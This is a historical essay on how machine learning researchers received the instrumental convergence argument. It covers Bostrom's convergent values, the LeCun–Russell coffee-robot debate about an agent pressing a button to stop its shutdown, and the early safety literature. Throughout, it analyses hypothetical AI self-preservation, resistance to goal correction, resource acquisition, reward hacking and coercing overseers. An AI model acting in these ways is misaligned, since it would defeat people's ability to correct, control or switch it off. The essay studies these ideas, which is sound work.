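Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995 and by 2012 directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *The Superintelligent Will* appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. He thanks three anonymous referees in the acknowledgements, along with several people already involved in the subject, such as Muehlhauser and Stuart Armstrong.

In a footnote, Bostrom credits Omohundro with two "pioneering" papers but objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Bostrom writes about instrumental values instead. One can ask whether survival is useful for making paperclips without knowing how the machine works inside. To argue that an agent will pursue what is useful to it, Bostrom claims that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its true instrumental reasons and act on them. Thorstad's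 complaint applies here, because an intelligent agent will also recognise its reasons for doing something else.

Bostrom also added the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis responds to the hope that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to have good goals. It concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom notes that some goals might be much harder to build into a machine than others.

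Bostrom argues that people can predict what a superintelligence would do, though orthogonality on its own might suggest otherwise. They can predict its behaviour from what its designers intended, from the human brain it copies (if it copies one), or from convergent instrumental reasons. Only the last of these works when nobody knows the machine's goals.

Bostrom discusses five convergent values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He doesn't list consistency in the economist's sense as a separate value. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to correct them if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker. So Bostrom was much less committed than Omohundro to the idea that AIs will make themselves fully rational.

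One of Bostrom's examples partly answers Yudkowsky's exception for one-off goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still be wrong about the count, so it can use more resources to check and recheck. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1 in 1,000 and every test halves it, the tenth test lowers the chance from 1 in 512,000 to 1 in 1,024,000. The improvement is tiny, but the test is still worth running if it has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do. Even a slight downside would eventually outweigh the shrinking improvements, though, so the example doesn't show that modest goals usually lead to unlimited acquisition.

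In the thesis itself, Bostrom asserts Goal Pursuit for "many" intelligent agents, a weaker claim than Omohundro's "almost every". But he goes further in the conclusion, writing that an agent that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

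That is close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but only under certain conditions. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is mostly about a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can colonise space easily. Agents without the technology may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort, and Bostrom says competition between superintelligences complicates matters in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". Many more people encountered the argument in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

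### Early critics

Some of the first objections came from people close to the AGI conferences. Mark Waser, who was on the programme committee in Memphis, argued in 2008 that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, so very capable systems would tend towards cooperation. Goertzel later objected that Omohundro's reasoning was evolutionary, and might hold for a population of AIs competing for resources but not for other arrangements. Omohundro had partly answered this in his talk, where he said he expected a system to look for weaknesses that no competitor had yet exploited. But a system without competitors would have less to gain from fixing them.

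*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems group at Utrecht University, raises another objection, that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside its search through chess positions. The post treats Omohundro's argument as a claim about existing kinds of AI. Omohundro partly invited this reading by including "all the systems we have discussed at this conference". But the talk was about what such systems would do once they became powerful enough to act in the world.

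The most careful early assessment of Omohundro's thesis is by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They looked for the hidden assumptions in five predictions, including his. They split his thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, but thought the strong claim, which is roughly Goal Pursuit, needed further assumptions.

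Their main counterexample was people. Bostrom and Armstrong had both argued that an AI could have any motivation a human can have. If so, a general law about AI motivation should fit humans too, but it fits them badly. Many people turn down high-powered careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Armstrong and colleagues cite the Puritan John Cotton, who thought that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. So the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom used to support the warning, also gives a reason to doubt that the drives are universal.

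Omohundro replied in later writing that the drives belong to rational agents with simplistic goals, which can include companies and political groups, while most humans balance narrow goals against compassion and other concerns. This answers the counterexample by narrowing the argument's scope. The restriction to simple goals also matches one of the assumptions that Armstrong and colleagues had identified, that realistic AIs will have fairly simple goals.

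They were also unconvinced that AIs would turn themselves into maximisers of expected utility:

- The full calculation is too expensive for any real agent, so the benefits of rationality are only partial.
- Utility maximisers sacrifice anything that their utility function leaves out. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might sensibly decide that the change is too dangerous.
- Being exploitable in theory may cost little in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money to the same trick over and over again.
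- Groups of agents may agree to forgo some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion.

Armstrong and colleagues added that even if AIs did seek power, this would be a problem only if they did so dangerously. The drives would have to be strong enough for an AI to sacrifice everything else to its goals, which they considered plausible but unproven. Twelve years later, Thorstad described this as the gap between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Armstrong and colleagues suggested treating Omohundro's account as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves. Designers could then explain how a particular AI would depart from the model, and whether that made the AI safer.

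Armstrong and colleagues also cited the repeated failures of the argument's critics as evidence for it. People had proposed many easy ways to dispose of the danger, sometimes in question sessions at conferences, and the argument's proponents had found a flaw in each one. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that AI designers would do well to keep the warning in mind. The critics' failures are only limited evidence that quick dismissals tend to be wrong, because the people who judged the objections were the ones who had made the argument.

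## Why did machine learning researchers set the argument aside?

Machine learning researchers had several chances to come across the argument, including in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. Its section on the risks of AI, which MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes at length, covers Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, Asimov's three laws of robotics, and Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should make an AI friendly from the start while allowing for flaws in their own designs. The section cites a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, so it probably comes from the 2010 edition. One futurist posted the passage to a forum under the title *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. "Dominant" was fair, since over 1,300 universities use the book, according to a publisher's note about Russell. But the technical chapters don't depend on the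 section, so a lecturer could skip it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was harder to miss. In 2014, the year it came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both warned about AI in public, and Bill Gates gave a quotation for its back cover. Musk also argued the point over dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reduced Musk's fear to the idea that machines smarter than people could turn against them, and mentioned *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

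That summary leaves out instrumental convergence. Bostrom's machine harms people because they are in the way of some other goal, while the machines in the films are simply hostile. Many of the objections researchers made over the next five years work well against the films but less well against Bostrom's argument.

### In a deep learning laboratory

David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, began a master's degree there in 2013, partly because he feared that AI could lead to human extinction. Montreal was then one of the few centres of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Krueger thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, be looking forward to machines replacing people, or not have really thought about it. He found that most of them hadn't really thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman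 AI, Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

Machine learning researchers did discuss the argument after *Superintelligence* came out. Krueger remembers most of his colleagues being annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and some dismissing the book as philosophy. His supervisor Yoshua Bengio, who changed his mind years later, thought people were reading too much science fiction. Krueger disagreed on the laboratory's mailing list, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. So at least one leading laboratory rejected the argument after discussing it at length.

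Bostrom was easy to dismiss as an outsider. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook and had been speaking about the danger since 2013, but Krueger recalls that people around him wrote Russell off too, as a "GOFAI" researcher. The term is short for "good old-fashioned AI" and refers to the approaches that came before machine learning. The label fitted badly, since in 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng, later a leading figure in deep learning, had published a paper at the machine learning conference ICML on inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. But if Krueger is right, co-writing the textbook gave Russell little authority among people who thought it described the wrong kind of AI.

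This is one person's memory of events more than a decade old, and Krueger has spent much of the time since arguing the other side. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, also describes this general mood, comparing academics' suspicion of AI safety to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra doesn't mention Russell, so Krueger is the only source for the GOFAI story.

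### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Ng, who had helped show that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be real one day but was too far off to work on.

The field's history gave researchers good reason to be wary of anyone who expected human-level AI soon. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes decades of promises that AI's leaders failed to keep. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In the 1980s companies sold "expert systems", programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, for jobs the programs couldn't do reliably, such as medical diagnosis. When the market collapsed, the field lost much of its funding. John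 Makhoul, a speech recognition researcher, told Koch and Peterson that the hype had made "AI" a dirty word.

Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not be sure how long the work would take. He also argued that people were spending huge sums on more capable AI but not on moving to Mars. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

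The asteroid example shows that distance alone is a poor reason for delay. But engineers know roughly what an asteroid is and how it will move. Ng's supporters could answer that nobody in 2015 knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so early safety work might address the wrong kind of machine. LeCun made this point in 2019, writing that until someone had at least a hint of a design for an autonomous and reasonably intelligent system, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*, 2019).

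LeCun added that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then did its task without regard to that objective. A photo classifier, for example, scores well on accuracy but takes no steps to become more accurate. Russell had claimed that the argument applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which covered "pretty much all present-day AI systems". LeCun's position was the stronger one, because Russell's claim confuses the score used in training with the goal, if any, of the trained system. But LeCun's objection was about the systems of 2019, and Russell was mainly worried about what would happen if people kept the same general plan and made the systems much more capable.

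### The coffee robot

The most debated objection was that machines have no evolved urge to survive or dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun (2019) argued that people associate intelligence with dominance only because the two went together in the history of violent primates. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Among other intelligent animals, they noted, female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans live mostly alone and don't seek dominance, though males of both species sometimes fight over mates. They concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

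People still make this argument, including Boudry (2026) in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*. It is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition. But Omohundro and Bostrom hadn't based their arguments on instinct, and neither had Russell in an earlier article for *Scientific American*, which also published Zador and LeCun.

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with a small Markov decision process. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off, and it has a button that disables the human. Russell pointed out that the best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread that followed.

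Suppose the coffee in this example is worth 1 and that, if the robot leaves the human alone, the human will switch it off with probability p before it finishes. Leaving the human alone is then worth 1 − p on average, and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it whenever p is above zero.

Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, since they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun said that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out safeguards, such as a penalty for harming people. If r is the chance that retaliation stops the robot, and c is the penalty, pressing the button is worth 1 − r − c, so the robot should press only if r + c is less than p. Russell's example sets r and c to zero. He complained that his critics were denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about the problem he had defined, but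 real designers could choose a different one, as Zador and LeCun pointed out.

A harder question is whether designers could make the penalties cover everything. Zador offered the reassurance that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. But a penalty for harming people wouldn't discourage the robot from doing that, and Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there were too many such exceptions for anyone to write them all into an objective.

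LeCun had several further lines of defence:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself. Yudkowsky had allowed for goals like this in 2001, and Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is a partial answer.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
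- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.
- People could correct the objective when problems appeared, as they correct children by teaching and companies by law. It would even be easier with machines, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

LeCun gave his own employer, Facebook, as an example of a company correcting its objectives. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, because people make mistakes with every new technology and then fix them.

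LeCun suggested that the real disagreement was over the risk of building a powerful system whose objective was wrong and somehow impossible to change. This was a fair summary, but the systems that worried Omohundro would be the hardest to correct, because he had argued that they would protect their goals from change. Repeated correction works well on systems that don't resist it, such as Facebook's ranking software. Russell thought fossil fuel companies were a closer example of the danger. They pursued a fixed objective, profit, and had spent decades successfully resisting attempts to change it.

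LeCun also raised an objection that nobody in the thread addressed. He asked why intelligent animals that live alone, such as orangutans, don't seek dominance if it is such a useful means. He concluded that instrumental goals must drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. This is an argument against Goal Pursuit, and a better one than the Scientific American article drew from orangutans. It resembles Armstrong and colleagues' point that many people don't seek power either. A defender could answer that an orangutan would gain little from ruling other orangutans, whereas money and computing power help with almost any project in a modern economy.

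LeCun insisted that he understood instrumental convergence, but he thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He therefore accepted something close to Goal Pursuit for badly designed machines, and disagreed mostly about how likely anyone was to build one. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

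Russell's example also doesn't prove the full thesis, because it covers one goal in one small world and doesn't show what proportion of goals would lead a machine to press the button. Nobody in the thread proposed a way to count such goals. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* found much confusion on both sides and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

Other objections got less attention. Russell wrote that the most common one among AI researchers was that people could "just switch it off", which he compared to thinking you can beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society for its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might understand them, but saw no reason it would care. The psychologist Steven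 Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to handle any serious risk. Russell replied that a safety culture works by having people point out how things could fail.

Futurists already knew most of this. *Book Review* (2020), on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people who worried about AI, warned that much of *Human Compatible* would be familiar to anyone who had been paying attention. But eleven years after Omohundro's talk, Russell was still explaining the first step of its argument to some of the most eminent people in machine learning.

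### A field that ran on benchmarks

The objections may not fully explain why so few machine learning papers dealt with the argument, since researchers often publish on questions whose importance others doubt. Koch and Peterson's history suggests another reason. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed funding speech recognition through competitions. Teams would build programs to transcribe new recordings, and the team with the most accurate program would win the grant. At the first competition, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules, and the next year it won easily.

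The method spread to other problems under the name "benchmarking". A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset and a way of scoring. According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarking turned AI researchers from would-be philosophers or psychologists into engineers with measurable targets, and a record score eventually became almost a requirement for publication at the main venues.

Instrumental convergence was a claim about machines that nobody had built, and there was no benchmark on which one paper could improve on the last. A student who wanted a career in machine learning had good reason to work on something else.

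Koch and Peterson don't discuss instrumental convergence, so this is an inference from their account. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. Their paper counts show that neural networks outgrew rival methods after 2012, but don't show why reviewers rejected papers. The field also kept some room for work without record scores. In 2017 NeurIPS gave an award to Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht for a ten-year-old paper, and in their speech they compared deep learning to alchemy because it had so little theory behind it. LeCun was furious, and compared sticking to methods that one can analyse to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

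The argument's supporters may also have done little to get it published. In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they said they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, were too busy, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. If safety researchers were also avoiding these venues ten years earlier, reviewers can't have rejected many papers on instrumental convergence, because few were submitted.

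Benchmarking therefore plausibly explains the shortage of papers, but it doesn't explain the hostility well. Researchers usually ignore a claim that doesn't fit their methods, but some wrote magazine articles against this one.

### Just out of the wilderness

Deep learning's history may explain some of the hostility. In the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, which were slow and hard to train. That changed in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, the year Facebook hired LeCun to start its AI laboratory. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Krueger thinks that people who had waited so long for success didn't want to hear that it might be bad.

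If this were the main cause, the long-time neural network researchers should have been more hostile than everyone else, and they should have softened as their position became secure. Neither prediction fits the evidence very well. Brooks, who had made his name in robotics, was hostile too, as was Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who accused Musk and Hawking of Luddism and wasn't a neural network pioneer either. Bengio had become more open to the idea by 2019, but LeCun, whose career had recovered in much the same way, was still arguing against it that year, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist and deep learning had taken over the field.

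Russell's own explanation was tribalism. He thought researchers were defending AI as a whole against what they took to be an attack. His main evidence was a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects, which stated that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found this an odd way to defend a field whose long-term goal was to build such machines. Zuckerberg's public reply to Musk also fits this explanation. He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Tribalism accounts for more of the critics than deep learning's years out of favor do, but it accuses them of bias when they had given arguments, some of which were good.

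### Lake Como, 1972

AI researchers had put the subject off before. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, included Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines among the readings. In a questionnaire, he also asked the participants when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

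John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told the meeting that it was "too early to speculate", but the group still listed possible dangers. These included people losing control of systems too complex to understand, help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. The participants then signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, without committing to any action.

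Powell calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous, and gives two motives. One was money. Michie knew that a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British funds away from work like his. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting about threats, but by the time it took place the agenda also covered benefits. Powell says only that the review might have influenced the change, though the timing fits. The other was confidence in the technology. McCarthy expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies, so it made sense to build the AI first.

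LeCun's reasoning in 2019 was similar. When Bengio worried that future systems might defeat people's attempts to set their objectives, LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. But funding can't have had the same influence in both periods, because British AI was about to lose its funding in 1972, while deep learning had more funding than ever in 2019. Researchers called the subject premature both times, so a fear of cuts may explain Michie's caution but isn't needed to explain the response in general.

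The meeting fits poorly with Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status complaints. McCarthy and Michie were about as eminent as AI researchers could be, yet no movement followed their discussion of a possible machine takeover. Michie tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976 and failed each time, partly because his colleagues weren't interested. The meeting is weaker evidence against the theory because the group, though worried, had no complaint about where the field was heading and wanted the research to continue. The later movement doesn't fit the proposition well either. Yudkowsky's institute had been publishing on the subject for more than a decade before Russell, the first leading AI researcher to take up the cause prominently, began to speak about it.

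## How did AI safety become an acceptable machine learning topic?

When LeCun and Russell argued about the coffee robot in 2019, AI safety already had large funders, a research centre at Berkeley and workshops at the main conferences. It had hardly any of these five years earlier, and much of the change began at a private meeting in Puerto Rico.

### San Juan, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought several dozen people to San Juan for a long weekend. The non-profit's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, Norvig, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's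 remarks without permission.

Veterans of the old mailing lists, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, spent three days in San Juan with researchers such as Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. The organisers of the 2008 conference in Memphis had put the futurist talks in a workshop after the conference, but the San Juan organisers gave them a limited place in the main programme. They asked Sunday morning's speakers, who were discussing how and when people might build human-level AI, to leave the question of whether machines would have goals until the afternoon. Bostrom and Musk were among the speakers at the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

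In an open letter, FLI then called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". FLI says over 8,000 people signed it. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor noted that the signatories included many AAAI Fellows. Research leaders from Facebook, LeCun's employer, also signed. But people could sign without believing anything about instrumental convergence, since most people want AI systems to do what we ask of them.

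### "A natural subgoal"

The argument was in an eight-page attachment with the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell, Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey drafted. Much of it concerns problems that don't require superintelligence, such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and proving that software has no bugs. It cites Omohundro and Bostrom near the end, in two paragraphs under the heading "Control".

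In the first, Russell and his co-authors write that if a system selects the actions that best allow it to complete a task, avoiding anything that would stop it from pursuing the task is "a natural subgoal", so it would rationally avoid being deactivated or repurposed. This is Goal Pursuit, restricted to systems that choose the best action for the task. They are more guarded about resources, writing only that "it has been argued" that acquiring them is another natural subgoal. They mention "undesired consequences" but don't predict that anyone will lose control of the world.

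Russell and his co-authors treated the drives, which Omohundro had presented as a conclusion, partly as an open research question. They asked when acquiring resources is an optimal strategy, and suggested experiments on simple systems that display these subgoals and research on agents that discount the future heavily. An agent with discount factor γ values a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its full value. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth less than a thousandth as much as the same reward now, so a chess robot that needed ten steps to obtain a second computer would have little reason to do so. If γ is 0.99, the delayed reward keeps about 90% of its value.

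"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) justified funding for long-term AI safety research by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. It also quoted a 2008–09 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on the behaviour of complex systems. A reader could therefore support the research agenda while doubting the scenario that had inspired part of it.

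Some people called the agenda "anti-AI" anyway. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the version revised for AAAI's magazine, rejected the charge in its conclusion and kept both paragraphs on subgoals. So a respectable AI magazine was willing to publish the argument in 2015, at least as a small part of a long list with Russell's name on it.

### Grants and workshops

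After the letter came out, Musk committed $10 million to FLI for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. Musk had already warned about AI in 2014 and spoken in San Juan, so the letter can't have been his only reason for giving, but it let him present the gift as support for what AI researchers wanted.

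Nearly 300 teams applied for grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which chose 37. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million FLI had planned to spend. FLI's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, or about $190,000 per team. The largest grant, $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a new Oxford-Cambridge AI policy research centre.

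The recipients included Rossi, Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI. Their participation made it harder to dismiss safety as a hobby for outsiders, but they weren't working on instrumental convergence. Veloso wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Dietterich wanted learning systems to recognise situations that their designers hadn't anticipated. Other teams studied autonomous weapons and the economy. MIRI's project was much closer to Omohundro's argument. In its project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI promised toy models of agents that avoid "default rational incentives" to resist having their goals corrected.

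FLI's annual report claims that the institute helped "the beneficial AI movement go mainstream in 2015". That is a fair description of the year for beneficial AI, but the movement had grown to include people who had never accepted Goal Pursuit.

Dewey, who had helped FLI run the grants, went on to manage Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had just founded at Berkeley. A student could now write a thesis on AI safety under Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, more than four times the total of FLI's first grants, to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory.

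The main conferences also began to include AI safety. At the 2015 NeurIPS symposium "Algorithms Among Us", Percy Liang of Stanford spoke about the difficulty of specifying what an AI should do. In 2016, ICML hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and reliability was a goal any engineer could share, whatever they thought of Bostrom.

### A robot that cleans offices

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley took the same approach much further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. They never published it at a main conference, but it became a standard introduction to the subject. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

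They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- *Reward hacking.* If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may simply close its eyes.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people can't check every decision.
- *Safe exploration.* It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
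- *Distributional shift.* Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each problem. To study side effects, for example, researchers could train an agent to move a block through a room full of vases, change the layout every time, and test whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to. For safe exploration, the paper suggested a set of environments as a possible benchmark, which instrumental convergence arguments had always lacked.

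"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence twice in its main text. The introduction gives superintelligent agents with the wrong objective as an example of "extreme scenarios" that one need not invoke to discuss accidents. Near the end, Amodei and colleagues describe a "Futurist Community" that worries about superintelligent AI, and contrast its more philosophical work with their own experiments on modern systems. They draw this distinction politely, crediting the futurists with studying several of the same problems. They cite Bostrom's book and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, but nothing by Omohundro.

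"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" briefly mentions agents that might block a human from shutting them down, in its discussion of ways to limit side effects. It calls this an interesting problem in its own right and refers readers to two papers, new at the time, that belong to the history of the formal models.

They never discuss agents that gather resources. The closest they come is a proposal to penalise influence. A cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, they suggest, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One way to measure influence is "empowerment", which they define as the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions A and its resulting state S′:

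empowerment = max I(A; S′)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, and I measures, in bits, how much the result reveals about the action. If n actions lead reliably to n different states, empowerment is log₂ n. An agent in a locked room that can reach only four places has 2 bits of empowerment, and a key that lets it reach 64 places raises this to 6 bits.

Amodei and colleagues point out that empowerment is a poor measure of danger. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

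Researchers usually rewarded empowerment instead of penalising it, because it gave agents something to do when they had no other reward. In earlier experiments, agents rewarded this way picked up keys and avoided walls. These results don't support instrumental convergence, since the designers had made influence the goal. Supporting evidence would have to show agents collecting keys while pursuing many unrelated goals, and Amodei and colleagues don't claim that they would.

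### Dropped, or taken apart?

*Concrete Problems* may have left out the drives in order to make safety acceptable, and it came close to saying so. It said that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and cited two critics of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. The paper named the objection and changed its terms to meet it, so we can tell that it was framing the subject for its audience without relying on its later success as evidence.

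*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* omitted instrumental drives, although its six authors were familiar with the argument for them. Paul Christiano had co-written a paper with Yudkowsky in 2014, and both he and another co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the San Juan conference. An FLI grant supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. A paper for machine learning researchers could have included the drives. MIRI's own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in July 2016, listed "averting instrumental incentives" as one of its eight topics.

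"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can also be read as breaking the argument into parts that people could study. The paper says that practical work on modern systems was likely to help against many risks, "both short- and long-term", and that research on reward hacking had so far been mostly theoretical. Some of the old reasoning clearly remains. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI indifferent to people would take the solar system apart for a tiny benefit. Amodei and colleagues write that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its environment might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". They also warn that when a human supplies the reward, an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This warning is as alarming as anything in Omohundro's talk, but it takes up one sentence in a long list of ways to hack a reward.

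Each reading is right about a different part of the argument. The idea that an agent can do damage because its objective leaves something out survived and became a research problem. The convergence claim, that agents with very different goals would have reason to take the same steps, dropped out. The cleaning robot breaks the vase because it is in the way, and breaking a vase wouldn't help with most other tasks, whereas disabling an off switch would help with nearly all of them. Amodei and colleagues do generalise across tasks, but only about people's preferences. A robot's owner probably doesn't want it to knock over the furniture, whether it is painting or cleaning.

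This matters because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. The simplest way to prevent side effects is to penalise any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes caused by nature or other agents. For example, it might stop the owner from moving the sofa.

Researchers made quick progress on the problems included in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper had suggested that an agent might learn Atari games from only a few explicit reward signals. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method at NeurIPS that trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI used a later version of this method to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. Thousands of people now work on such methods without needing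 to know about instrumental convergence.

The first theorems about instrumental convergence reached NeurIPS in 2021, four years after the Atari paper. Funding for AI safety was growing throughout that period, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain the delay well. The delay fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing better, but the Atari work also had results that anyone could check, which the arguments about drives did not yet have.

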